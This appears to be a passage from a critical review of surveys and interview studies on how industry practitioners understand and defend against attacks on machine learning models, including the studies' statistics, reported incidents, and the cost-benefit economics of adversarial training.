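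To get a single score for each person, Boenisch and colleagues used factor analysis, a method that looks for a hidden quantity behind answers that tend to go together. Someone who knows about poisoning is more likely to know about evasion too, and the method treats this shared tendency as awareness. Five of the eighteen items were too weakly related to the rest, so the researchers dropped them. They then rescaled each raw score $F$ to lie between 0 and 1:

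$$s = \frac{F - F_{\min}}{F_{\max} - F_{\min}}, \qquad F_{\min} = -1.55, \quad F_{\max} = 2.21.$$

The median score was 0.389, and the paper's main conclusion is that awareness was relatively low. The score can't support this because it only measures respondents relative to one another. As Boenisch and colleagues point out, 0 is the lowest score in the sample and 1 is the highest. Raw scores of this kind also average zero by construction. Here they ran from −1.55 to 2.21, so the average respondent gets 1.55/3.76, or 0.41, whether the group knows a great deal or almost nothing. If the best-informed person had scored 3.0 instead of 2.21 and everyone else had stayed the same, the median would have fallen to about 0.32, even though nobody knew less.

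The score also covers more than attacks on machine learning. Its thirteen items include access control, which is ordinary security, and homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. The five items that the researchers dropped included adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by training it on adversarial examples. So a privacy engineer could score well without knowing how to defend a model against evasion.

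The plain counts are better evidence. About a quarter of respondents had heard of none of the four attacks, though each attack was familiar to more than half. The share who had heard of none was probably higher among practitioners in general, since the invitation mentioned security and people took part out of interest. The paper also reports that 10–20% had "implemented an attack", for example to test a defence. That figure is impossible to interpret because, according to the paper's description of the questionnaire, people were asked whether they had implemented measures *against* the attack.

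The score does work for comparing respondents. It rose with years of experience, with a rank correlation of 0.36. People who developed their own machine learning applications or tools also scored higher. A randomly chosen developer would outscore a randomly chosen non-developer about two times in three. Boenisch and colleagues found no clear effect of academic degree or company size, though with 83 people spread over nine size categories they could easily have missed one. Securing their models was important or very important to 54 respondents, but these ratings had almost no relation to how much respondents knew (a correlation of 0.07). Microsoft's interviews had found the same gap between how important people considered security and how much they knew about it.

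Only 25 respondents had learned about the subject at university, compared with 61 who had learned through practice and 56 through self-study. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) presents poor university training as a significant reason practitioners struggle to assess their own systems. That is plausible, but the questionnaire supports it only weakly, because most respondents ticked several sources of knowledge and Boenisch and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of each.

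The answers about protective measures fit the interviews. The most common measures were general ones such as access control, cleaning the data and tracking where it came from, which up to half of respondents had implemented. Far fewer had used measures designed for machine learning, and most didn't know the specialised privacy techniques. Some relied on their suppliers, as did the organisations Microsoft had interviewed. Asked how European data protection law had changed their work, one person answered that they had "checked some boxes in AWS", Amazon's cloud service. Some respondents in companies of every size said that nobody was in charge of securing the models, a problem that later interviews examined more closely.

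### Confusion, or a wider view?

The abstract of the 2022 paper states that practitioners "often confuse" machine learning security with other threats. Bieringer and colleagues were more hesitant in the preprint. They wrote that the distinction is clear in research but might not matter in practice, because the company has lost its data whether the attacker deceived an employee, exploited a software flaw or queried the model. Perhaps practitioners see the problem correctly, and the distinction mainly reflects how researchers divide up their work.

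This is convincing when a company is judging how bad the loss would be, but not when it is choosing a defence. Passwords and encryption can stop an intruder from copying the file that contains a model, but they can't stop a paying customer from copying the model through queries she is entitled to make. A company that thinks of model theft only as a kind of break-in may protect its servers well and never limit the number of queries.

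Whether a remark was a mistake therefore depends on the system. The retail participant was wrong about poisoning if customers' uploads reached the training data. The healthcare employee who brought up keys may have been right, because an outsider would need a key to attempt evasion if only staff with valid keys could send inputs to the model. Many respondents to the later questionnaire also dismissed attacks because outsiders had no access. The interview guide had no direct question about who could query each model or contribute to its data, so the number of real mistakes is unknown.

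Knowing the terminology also isn't a reliable sign of how well a practitioner understands attacks. The retail participant had attended lectures on adversarial machine learning but still associated poisoning with neural networks, although it works on other kinds of model too. The computer vision participant reported no security training but correctly described how someone could send in 100,000 images, collect the results and build a copy of the model. The participant who had seen real fraud knew the standard attacks but still grouped gaps in "the AI or the processes" together, which accurately described what the criminals did.

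The follow-up questionnaire gave similar results. In *Why do so?*, a short paper on those results, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) report that an opening question about AI security drew more answers about unrelated security problems than about attacks on learning. One respondent explained that traditional attacks "still seem to be most prevalent", and evasion and poisoning less so. This person could distinguish the two kinds of attack and had decided which to worry about first. Others wrote only "data security" or "data leak", so they may have set the same priority or may not have distinguished the two.

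## 2022–2023: A survey of 139 practitioners on concern, attacks and mitigations

After the fifteen interviews, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 people to find out how common such beliefs were. At a workshop in 2022, they claimed only "evidence for circumventions of AI systems in practice". In their full study, published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2023, they used five answers to support the stronger and more specific conclusion that evasion and poisoning had occurred.

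### Who answered

Social media posts brought in few respondents. The researchers recruited more by joining Slack groups for practitioners and messaging members one by one. They had 104 respondents after two and a half months and kept recruiting until they reached 139, because not everyone answers every question. When too few women had responded, they approached women's groups, and the final sample included 20 women.

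The sample included 33 machine learning engineers, 29 machine learning researchers and 28 data scientists. Eighteen people worked in healthcare and 15 in IT security, and smaller numbers worked in marketing, finance, computer vision and other fields. About 69% of their organisations were in the United States or Europe. Forty respondents had taken a course on adversarial machine learning.

Some respondents had little chance of seeing an attack. Thirty-five were academics without industry experience. At most 59 of the 139 worked on projects with models that had been in production for at least a year. That number may be 50, because the published counts and percentages disagree.

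### Worries before anyone named an attack

The researchers began the questionnaire by asking respondents for the most pressing security challenges in their daily work and AI systems. They then sorted the answers by subject, and one answer could count under several subjects.

| Subject | Times coded | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 52 | Leaks, health records, sharing data safely |
| Ordinary cybersecurity | 35 | Access control, flaws in open-source packages |
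| AML | 21 | Poisoning (7), evasion (3), model stealing (1) |
| Security in the organisation | 20 | Convincing managers of a risk, protecting intellectual property |
| Privacy | 16 | Complying with European data protection law |
| General machine learning | 10 | Explaining a model's decisions, data that changes over time |

At most 21 people, or 15% of the sample, brought up attacks on machine learning unprompted. Grosse and colleagues find it notable that so many answers were about something else "although we had explicitly asked for AML". But the question asked about security challenges in general, so "user access control" was a valid answer. The count of 21 may also be too low, because 28 of the 52 data codes went to vague answers such as "data leak", some of which may have referred to attacks on machine learning.

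Respondents then estimated their risk of falling victim to an attack within twelve months. Twenty-four (17.2%) called it high or very high, and 69 (49.6%) called it low or very low. The paper presents these figures as the expected likelihood of an AML attack, but the question was about any attack "related to your AI based workflows, products, or systems", which would include a stolen password for a training server. The half who rated this broader risk as low presumably expected AML attacks to be even rarer.

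### Some people worried about an attack that doesn't exist

After these general questions, respondents rated five real attacks and the made-up one, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. That attack is impossible because training data can change a model's parameters but can't delete a file.

Some respondents still rated the made-up attack as highly relevant. They may have been agreeing with whatever the questionnaire presented. They may also have read the description generously, because a data file containing malicious code could delete a model. The description was also confusing, since the attack deletes "an untrained model" in the first sentence but deletes the model after training in the second.

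As a group, respondents distinguished the real attacks from the made-up one. The average score was 2.37 for poisoning, 1.99 for evasion, 1.76 for backdoors, 1.71 for both membership inference and model stealing, and 0.26 for the made-up attack. Some respondents did find the made-up attack relevant, though. The researchers left that attack out of their analysis of reasons but kept these respondents' ratings of the other attacks. Some of the reported concern is therefore probably just a tendency to say yes, which inflates the level of concern for every attack but matters less for comparisons between attacks.

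The averages also seem to include answers that weren't ratings. The four ratings apparently ran from 1 for "irrelevant" to 4 for "very relevant", yet the made-up attack has an average of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 1.85. Even on a scale from 0 to 4, an average of 0.26 would allow a standard deviation of about 1 at most, so some answers must have counted as negative numbers. These were probably "I don't know" and "I don't understand threat scenario", because the comparisons include all 139 people. An attack's average can therefore rise because people worry about it more or because more of them understand the description.

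Poisoning scored highest, as it had in Microsoft's 2020 interviews, though it also had the advantage of coming first in the questionnaire.

### What the 24 circumventions were

Twenty-four of the 139 respondents, or 17.3%, said they had experienced at least one circumvention of their AI systems. Seven reported one, six reported two, three reported three or four, and eight reported more than four. The questionnaire asked each of them to describe the most severe one.

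| Most severe circumvention | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other ordinary attack | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

The four ordinary attacks had nothing to do with how a model learns. In two, attackers stole computing power, in one case to mine cryptocurrency. In another, they intercepted traffic between two workflows, and the fourth involved a botnet. The researchers assumed that the six data breaches were also ordinary but couldn't be sure.

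That leaves five respondents, or 3.6%, who described evasion or poisoning. In two of the three evasion cases, image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles had led to dangerous path planning. Both respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. If they were right, these cases were safety failures rather than attacks, and the count falls to three respondents, or 2.2%.

One of the three wrote only of "ML systems being retrained to provide false outputs", without identifying who did the retraining or why. The other two described deliberate acts. In one case, job seekers sent spam to improve their chances with a recruitment system. In the other, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". Sabotaging labels is poisoning, though stalling is not. So two respondents, or 1.4%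 of the 139, clearly described a deliberate attack on learning.

The true number could be much higher. Nine people left the description empty or wrote something like "no details" or "brute force attacks". If all nine had met evasion or poisoning, the total would rise from five to 14, or 10.1% of the 139 practitioners. Adding the six data breaches, any of which might have been an attack such as membership inference, would bring it to 20, or 14.4%. The total could be higher still, because 17 of the 24 had experienced more than one circumvention but described only the worst, and the others may have included attacks on models.

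Answers elsewhere in the questionnaire suggest that the descriptions missed some cases. When asked about membership inference, one respondent wrote that users tested comments to find out which ones set off the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared what they learned. This is a search for an evasion attack. Another respondent had seen poisoning and evasion in a penetration test, where the attackers work for the company. A third described "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which one very common family of malware had skewed the training data and made the new model worse than the old one. That respondent blamed a badly configured filter. The paper doesn't make clear whether these three people were among the 24.

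It is also unclear which respondents belong in the denominator. If none of the 35 academics reported a circumvention, the share among everyone else would be 24 of 104, or 23%. Respondents whose companies have no model in use are unlikely to have seen anyone evade one. The 17.3% is best read as the share of a mixed group who remembered something going wrong that they were willing to call a circumvention. The 17.3%, 1.4% and 3.6% figures can't be used as rates of attacks on machine learning. Even if the sample had been random, which it wasn't, three cases in 139 would be compatible with a true share between about 0.5% and 6%.

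The survey does establish that such attacks happen, since a few credible cases are enough to show that. In both clear cases, the people who interfered had ordinary motives and used ordinary methods. They did not need the mathematics found throughout the research literature, and neither did the fraudsters whom one of Bieringer and colleagues' interviewees had described.

### Reasons for taking an attack seriously or dismissing it

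After each rating, respondents explained their choice in their own words. For evasion, 54 people explained a high rating and 49 a low one. For poisoning, the numbers were 69 and 51. The counts below include only codes on which both coders agreed, and a dash means the reason wasn't among those reported for that attack.

| Reason | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| *Relevant:* it would make the model perform worse | 11 | 9 |
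| *Relevant:* it is a safety matter | 6 | 9 |
| *Relevant:* it applies to our use of the model | 3 | 10 |
| *Relevant:* it would lead to wrong decisions | 4 | 4 |
| *Relevant:* it could introduce bias | 3 | 3 |
| *Relevant:* no argument given | 4 | 9 |
| *Irrelevant:* the attacker can't reach the data | 11 | 14 |
| *Irrelevant:* it doesn't apply to our use of the model | 10 | 9 |
| *Irrelevant:* nobody would want to, or be able to | 7 | 8 |
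| *Irrelevant:* we have a defence | 4 | 5 |
| *Irrelevant:* a person checks the data | – | 5 |
| *Irrelevant:* it is hard to do | 3 | 3 |

People who took the attacks seriously mostly wrote about consequences. One said that the company's models inform its decisions, so "wrong models imply wrong decisions". The answers about safety are weaker evidence of concern about attackers. One of the six people who called evasion a safety matter wrote that "it may be a case of overfitting", an ordinary fault in which a model learns its training examples too closely. These respondents worried about wrong outputs, whatever the cause, but their ratings still count as concern about evasion.

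The most common reason for dismissing either attack was that the attacker couldn't reach the data. For poisoning, this makes sense if the attacker is an outsider. One company's training data came from clinical studies it ran itself, which an outsider would find hard to tamper with. But the argument doesn't cover insiders such as the labellers in the sabotage case, who had access to the training data because their job was to label it.

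The same argument is much weaker for evasion, because the attacker only has to submit an input. Some of the confusion may come from the questionnaire, which described evasion as "altering test data to harm model performance during deployment". Researchers use "test data" for anything a model receives after training, but many practitioners take it to mean a stored set of examples for checking a model before release, which nobody outside the company can edit. One respondent listed role-based access controls, time-limited tokens and encryption as protection against evasion, which would make sense if the attacker had to change a stored file. Another wrote that corrupting podcast audio would mean corrupting it at several distributors, but a podcaster who wanted to fool the model could alter the recording before uploading it. Five more respondents answered the evasion question with remarks about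 training data.

So we can't tell from the 11 dismissals how many systems were really closed to evasion. Some of the 11 may have been right, since an outsider has few ways to alter the inputs of a model that only receives readings from the company's own machines. Researchers later measured outsiders' access directly.

Respondents judged the other attacks more by what they would lose. Twenty-one people worried about membership inference because of the resulting data breach, and a few feared that clients could learn about their competitors. Nine dismissed it because their data wasn't sensitive, which is a sound reason if the data is already public. Thirteen thought model stealing didn't apply to how they used their model, seven thought outsiders couldn't query it, and three thought they replaced their models too often for a copy to be worth much. Doubts about whether anyone would attack were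 most common for backdoors, for which 14 people saw no plausible attacker. Three thought another threat was more likely, including one who thought a backdoor would cost an attacker more than "efficient traditional attacks".

### What went with more mitigations

On average, respondents ticked about three of the seven security measures on the checklist. Grosse and colleagues used ordinal regression, which predicts an ordered outcome from several factors at once, to find out which respondents ticked more. The number rose with past circumventions ($p = 0.012$), the expected risk of an attack ($p = 0.013$) and maturity, meaning how far the respondent's projects had progressed towards long-term use ($p = 0.004$). Company size made no detectable difference ($p = 0.87$).

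The effects are moderate. Judging by the published coefficients, two respondents who matched on the other factors would differ by roughly two ticks if one saw a very low risk and the other a very high risk.

The data fit several explanations equally well. Companies may well defend themselves after an attack. A company that runs security tests and keeps incident reports will notice more circumventions, so the measures may have led to the reports. Someone who works on such measures every day may also expect more attacks. And because one person answered for each company, at a single point in time, a security-minded employee may remember more incidents and know about more measures than a colleague would. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same companies over time.

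The circumventions in this calculation also include the cryptocurrency miners, the data breaches and the answers that nobody could classify. A company that introduced an incident response plan after a data breach would strengthen the statistical link even if it had done nothing about evasion.

None of the factors that Grosse and colleagues tried predicted who had experienced a circumvention, though they had expected industry, maturity and company size to matter. They list this among their main results, but with only 24 cases, it is weak evidence that these factors have no effect. The estimated effect of maturity, for instance, ranged from slightly negative to clearly positive.

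### What went with more concern

Respondents who had taken a course on AML rated all five real attacks as more relevant than other respondents did. The researchers compared the groups with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether members of one group tend to give higher answers than members of another. Its result, $U$, is easier to interpret after division by the number of possible pairs:

$$P = \frac{U}{n_1 n_2}.$$

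$P$ is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the first group gives a higher answer than a randomly chosen member of the second, with ties counting as half. For evasion, $U$ was 2,580 with groups of 40 and 99, so $P$ is 0.65. If the course made no difference, $P$ would be 0.5.

People who had taken a course didn't rate the made-up attack significantly higher ($p = 0.33$), so they weren't simply giving high ratings to everything. But part of the difference may reflect better understanding rather than more worry. If "I don't understand" counted as a negative number, a course that taught people to recognise the attacks would raise their average even if it left them no more worried.

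The 15 people in IT security companies were more concerned than the rest about backdoors ($P = 0.74$), evasion and membership inference. This is plausible for evasion and backdoors, because companies that sell malware detectors face opponents who want to get past those detectors. The 18 healthcare workers showed no sign of the greater concern about membership inference that the researchers had expected ($p = 0.7$), but the test could easily have missed a difference in such a small group. People who expected an attack within a year rated poisoning and evasion as more relevant. Those who had already experienced a circumvention did not rate any attack significantly higher, perhaps because so few of the circumventions had involved these attacks.

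Some of these differences may be due to chance. The appendix reports 39 comparisons between groups of respondents, with uncorrected $p$-values. If none of the groups really differed, about two of the 39 would still fall below the usual 0.05 threshold. A strict correction would accept only values below 0.0013 (0.05 divided by 39). None of the results for AML courses or IT security companies would pass. Only one result would, which is that women rated backdoors as less relevant than men did, although the researchers had expected women to be at least as concerned. Strict correction is conservative when tests overlap as much as these do, and the results for AML courses all point the same way, so they are still more believable than any single comparison. The IT security results are based on 15 people and need to be replicated.

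Self-selection makes the link between courses and concern harder to interpret. The researchers recruited some participants from among users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, who have probably studied adversarial machine learning and have good reason to call it relevant to their work. A few dozen such people could account for the whole difference even if no course changed anyone's mind. Grosse and colleagues accept that cause and effect could run either way, since worried people also look for information.

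A few of the paper's numbers need correcting. The text gives $p = 0.0024$ for the finding that people with AML knowledge reported more mitigations, but the appendix gives 0.05. Only 0.05 fits the reported $U$ of 2,403, so the finding has borderline statistical significance.

The paper also compares 48 people in technical roles with 91 in non-technical roles, but these group sizes are almost certainly swapped. The engineers, researchers and data scientists alone add up to 90, while the domain experts, auditors and product owners come to only 17, and another 25 or so described their own role, such as "consultant" or "CEO". In the appendix, the sentence introducing the comparison puts technical roles in the left column, but the column heading puts them in the right. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion that the two groups didn't differ significantly, but it does change which group reported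 more circumventions on average. The group of 48 had the higher average, and with the labels corrected, that is the less technical group.

### Attackers who use AI

Grosse and colleagues compare their results with a survey in *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2021), which they cite as showing that organisations see 24 of 33 "offensive AI" techniques as a significant threat. Mirsky and colleagues use the term for both attacks that use AI and attacks against AI, so the two surveys differ in subject, though they are easy to confuse.

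Most of the techniques in the survey use AI to attack a victim, for example by writing phishing messages, guessing passwords or finding flaws in software. Only a few, such as stealing a model or fooling face recognition, attack the victim's own AI. At the fraud-scoring bank, a criminal might use AI to clone a customer's voice and persuade a clerk to reset a password, which would work just as well if the bank had no models. A thief who splits a purchase into amounts that the fraud model tends to pass is attacking the bank's AI, and may need no AI to do it. The bank would train its clerks against the first attack and test its model against the second.

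Mirsky and colleagues put 204 questions to 22 experts, half of them academics, who gave their personal views rather than their organisations'. Several came from the researchers' own institutions, including Microsoft, Purdue University and the University of Cagliari.

Nor did the experts say which techniques were significant threats. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on the attacker's profit $P$, how achievable it was ($A$), how easily a defender could defeat it ($D$) and the harm it would do ($H$). After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the researchers calculated

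$$T = H \cdot \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(P + A)}{D}$$

and called a technique a significant threat if $T$ was above 1. The result is sensitive to small changes. Suppose experts give a technique 5 out of 7 for profit, achievability and harm, and 3 out of 7 for how easily a defender could defeat it. The first three become 0.67 and the last 0.33, so $T$ is 1.33. If they rate it one point easier to defeat, $T$ drops to 0.89 and the technique no longer counts.

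The number 24 comes from the summary. The results section gives 23, or 72%, which is correct for the 32 techniques shown in the chart but not for 33. The journal version, published under the same title (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2023), had 35 respondents, 19 of them from industry, and the number of significant threats fell to 19 of 32. Evading intrusion detection systems, which is an attack on AI when the detector is a trained model, was the least serious of the significant threats in 2021. It ranked twelfth in the journal version, and rankings that change this much with 13 more respondents are a poor guide to what industry thinks.

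Grosse and colleagues also write that Mirsky and colleagues expected offensive AI to appear within twelve months, and that their own respondents' answers didn't confirm this. Mirsky and colleagues were quoting a 2020 survey by the market research company Forrester, in which 49% of 102 cybersecurity organisations expected attackers to be using AI within a year. Grosse and colleagues had asked about attacks on respondents' own AI systems rather than attacks that use AI, so both sets of respondents could have been right.

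## 2023: Why companies do not deploy the defences researchers publish

Grosse and colleagues asked mostly about general security measures. Defences designed for attacks on machine learning appear to be much rarer. To find out why, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. Only one had ever implemented such a defence, and nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning.

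### Who took part

Mink and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a website where freelancers find work, and advertised the interview as a job paying $89 for 90 minutes. Applicants needed at least a year's experience building predictive models in a company, or gathering data for them. The advertisement didn't mention security, so people interested in security had no special reason to apply. The researchers invited 23 people and dropped two who turned out to lack the experience. The final data also include a trial interview with an acquaintance.

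The participants came from 14 countries and worked on house prices, sales forecasts, faulty car parts, call transcription, oil and gas reserves, and military data, among other things. Most were early in their careers, with a median of three years' experience and an average age of 27. Three were students and two were out of work, so some were presumably describing past jobs. None was employed as a security specialist, so the study's findings about security teams come from people outside those teams.

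The interviews averaged 80 minutes. They began with how participants learned new things and what they were working on, then covered general security and finally adversarial machine learning (AML). The interviewers asked participants to explain AML in their own words before defining it. Some participants confused it with generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing synthetic data.

Two researchers coded each transcript and settled their disagreements in meetings. They didn't calculate kappa, because they wanted to discover which obstacles exist, not how common they are. Most findings are therefore described with words like "several". The exact counts are mostly zeros and ones. One participant had tested a model for weaknesses to attack, none monitored a model for attacks, and none knew of a software tool for defending a model.

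### Three barriers, one after another

In their conference slides, Mink and colleagues arranged the barriers in a sequence. Practitioners have to learn that the attacks exist, then work out whether their own systems are vulnerable, then get the time and authority to do something about it.

The field produces far more new material than anyone can read, so participants learned mainly what their projects, compulsory training or degree courses required. These hardly ever included adversarial machine learning (AML). Company security training covered passwords and phishing. Clients and managers, who set the goals of many projects, were unlikely to ask for protection against attacks they didn't know about. Three participants had encountered AML at university and could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms.

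One data scientist, whose models summarised clients' contracts, knew that the data had to be kept safe but learned only during the interview that a model could have security problems of its own. Someone who can query such a model may be able to extract information about the contracts it was trained on. The participant had tried to keep up with machine learning by reading research papers, but found that the papers skipped the basics and needed three or four readings.

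Assessing a model's resistance to attack is also difficult. Participants routinely measured their models' accuracy, but on inputs that nobody had designed to fool them. A model can do very well on such a test and still fail on most inputs that an attacker has optimised. One participant monitored for problems by comparing current data with last month's, which might reveal a flood of poisoned examples but would probably miss a few evasive inputs. Another invited colleagues to try to break a new model and promised a treat to anyone who succeeded. Mink and colleagues point out that such testing is unlikely to find attacks calculated from a model's parameters. It might well find cruder tricks, though, like those used by the fraudsters and job seekers in the earlier studies.

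The paper's clearest case of a wrong assessment is an engineer whose company let outsiders use its models through an API. The engineer thought adversarial examples were possible only for someone who got deep inside the company's "backend" and could modify its data, but an attacker only has to send inputs to the API. However, the slides attribute the same remark to a different participant, who forecast sales from internal data and may have been right that an attacker would need to break in. The paper is more likely to be correct, since it describes the engineer's situation in detail. Participants also formed similar misconceptions while the interviewers were explaining AML to them, and clearing these up took a detailed discussion.

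Someone who recognises a weakness may have nobody to report it to. Different teams often handle the training data and the finished model, and an attack such as a backdoor involves both. One data engineer knew little about the models that would use the data, and several data scientists didn't know how their data had been gathered. When asked who should protect the model, some participants named the security programmer, and others named the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company.

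A logistics engineer with 14 years' experience said that defending models was "not my problem". Projects at the engineer's workplace ran on such short schedules that nobody had time or energy for it. The engineer thought customers would accept a less accurate model if an attack could otherwise make the project collapse. An analyst in government finance thought banks would not, because they lose money whenever accuracy falls. The analyst wanted security staff to adapt instead of the modellers. A defence contractor thought adequate protection would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year.

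Many participants hoped to find ready-made defences in the libraries and cloud services they already used, much as the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed relied on their suppliers. Several free toolkits were available, but none of the participants had heard of them.

The phrase "root cause analysis" in the paper's subtitle is too strong. Only one of Mink and colleagues' participants had implemented a defence, so there was almost no one to compare the others with. Teams may be just as isolated in companies that do protect their models. Knowledge can also come after attacks, as it seems to have done for the defence contractor. This participant was the only one who had been given a task involving AML and the only one with specialist colleagues to consult, and said this was because "we see it all the time".

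### What adversarial training costs

The participants who worried about time and accuracy had good reason to. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence against evasion, trains a model on attacked inputs. In the notation used for evasion, with $\ell$ as the model's error and $\delta$ as the attacker's change to the input, it looks for parameters that solve

$$\min_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon} \ell\big(f(X+\delta,\omega),\,Y\big)\right].$$

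The inner part finds the most damaging change no larger than $\varepsilon$, and the outer part adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. The training program must repeat both steps for every batch of examples.

The method is slow because the search for the damaging change usually takes several steps, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary training update. With ten steps and then the update itself, training takes roughly eleven times as long. *Generalist++* (2025) describes large-scale use as still limited by the computation required, and its experiments on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, use three steps instead of ten. By the same count, that is about four times the computation of ordinary training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) uses two steps for a large image-and-text model, and adapts an existing model instead of training one from scratch. The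 work ran on one machine with four high-end processors. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the extra computation at 100 to over 1,000 times, but their source is from 2018 and the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

The loss of accuracy can be harder to accept, because it lasts as long as the model is in use. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On average, the adversarially trained models were between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points less accurate on normal inputs, depending on the dataset and the size of the attack. For ImageNet the loss was 8.5 points. The 17.5-point figure is less certain, because Bunzel had to compare most of the models behind it with ordinary models of a similar design rather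 than the same one. With exact matches only, it falls to 14 points.

These losses may be smaller for the newest models, since the comparison stops in 2024 and accuracy had been rising. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.6% on normal images and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, though some of that gain probably comes from better underlying designs. Newer training methods can also reduce the loss. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tests models that identify where a photograph was taken. With plain adversarial training, two such models lost 9.5 and 6.9 points within three passes through the data. The most robust versions trained with the new method lost less than five points.

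In return, the company gets protection against only some of the attacks it trained for. Bunzel's ImageNet models classified an average of only 47% of attacked images correctly when the attack could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255. Adversarial training gives no assurance against a sticker that changes a few pixels completely, and it isn't designed to stop poisoning or model stealing. *TASER* (2026), which adds a step to adversarial training, reports improved robustness but cautions that its results don't establish protection against attacks of other sizes. According to *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), standard adversarial training methods also often sharply reduce performance on other kinds of input, including ordinary and corrupted images.

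### When a defence pays for itself

A company can compare these costs with the damage it expects to avoid. If $C$ is the yearly cost of a defence, $p$ the probability of an attack in that year, and $L$ the loss that the defence would prevent if the attack came, the defence pays when

$$C < p \times L.$$

In the fraud-scoring bank example, suppose a successful evasion campaign would cost the bank €2 million (all figures here are invented). Adversarial training would prevent half of that loss and cost €300,000 a year, with €100,000 going to computing and staff and €200,000 lost because the less accurate model makes more mistakes on ordinary payments. A stricter cap on attempts per card would prevent a quarter of the loss and cost €10,000 a year.

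| Probability of a campaign this year | Net benefit of adversarial training | Net benefit of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −€250,000 | +€15,000 |
| 30% | €0 | +€140,000 |
| 60% | +€300,000 | +€290,000 |

If the bank can only estimate that the probability is between 5% and 60%, it can't use the rule to decide whether to use adversarial training. The cap is worth having anywhere in that range, because it breaks even at 2%. Introducing the cap first also weakens the case for adversarial training, because only €1.5 million of losses would remain for it to reduce. If adversarial training still prevents half of those losses, its break-even probability rises from 30% to 40%. This may be one reason companies have many cheap, general measures and few specialised ones.

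Economists have a more detailed version of the rule, the Gordon–Loeb model, which *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains. In this model, the probability of a breach falls as the company spends more, usually with diminishing returns. The main result is that it is generally uneconomical to spend more than 37% of the expected loss (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2007). If the bank's probability is 5%, its expected loss is €100,000, so it should spend no more than about €37,000. But this limit depends on the probability, which the bank doesn't know.

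Raff and colleagues apply the same reasoning to individual predictions. They assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that a robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on normal ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice when its loss of accuracy is smaller than the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the limit is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

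Few of the models that Bunzel examined would meet such a limit. Bunzel's averages also make it possible to drop the assumption that robust models handle attacked inputs as well as normal ones. Let $z$ be the accuracy lost on normal inputs, $R$ the share of attacked inputs that the robust model gets right, $q$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $k$ the cost of an error caused by an attacker relative to an ordinary error. The robust model then breaks even when

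$$(1-q)\,z = k\,q\,R.$$

With the ImageNet averages of $z = 0.085$ and $R = 0.47$, and equal costs, about 15% of all inputs would have to be attacks for a robust model to be worthwhile. If an attacker's success costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary error, one input in 550 is enough. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ this much, since a borrower who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a criminal may have moved the money abroad. They still conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust models, because attacks are unlikely or cheaper measures can stop them. They base this conclusion on their own judgements of the probabilities, listed in a table as "low", "medium" or close to zero.

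The probability also depends on a company's defences and on how much effort an attack takes. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a game in which the defender invests first and the attacker decides whether an attack is worth the effort. When attacks take little effort in the simulations, attackers succeed 58% of the time even after the defender has invested. When attacks take enough effort, the existing defences deter them and extra spending is wasted. A year without attacks may therefore mean that nobody is interested in the bank's model, or that the bank's present measures are keeping attackers away, in which case removing them would be a mistake.

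Expected loss also leaves out how bad the worst case is. In *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics*, Carfora and Orlando argue that companies should consider worst-case scenarios as well as the average. If one large fraud could bankrupt a bank, it might sensibly spend more than the rule allows, just as people buy insurance that costs more than they expect to claim on average.

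### Did they not know, or did they judge correctly?

Mink and colleagues assume that the missing defences are a problem, but an older argument supports the opposite view. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) defended computer users who ignore security advice, arguing that the effort of following it outweighs the losses the attacks would cause. A company that does nothing about evasion may have made a similar calculation, or would have reached the same answer if it had.

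The interviews are strong evidence against the first possibility, at least for the participants themselves. People who have never heard of an attack can't have weighed its risk, and only one of the 21 had tested a model for such weaknesses. Somebody else in the company might have weighed it, though. One participant in banking had never worked on a project with the security team, and so might not have known if that team had considered attacks on the models and accepted the risk.

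The second possibility is that practitioners were right not to deploy defences, but didn't know why. Someone who forecasts government finances from official statistics, for a handful of colleagues, may lose nothing by not knowing about evasion. Lack of knowledge explains why a company has no defence, while the expected-loss rule is about whether it needs one, so both explanations can be true of the same company. I expect their relative importance to vary a lot. The engineer with the public API misunderstood the attack, but even in that case Mink and colleagues don't show that an attack was likely or would have done much harm.

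Existing survey data can't show whether companies don't use these defences out of good judgement or lack of knowledge. Grosse and colleagues found more mitigations among respondents who expected an attack, which fits good judgement. They also found more concern among respondents who had taken a course on adversarial machine learning, which fits a lack of knowledge among the rest.

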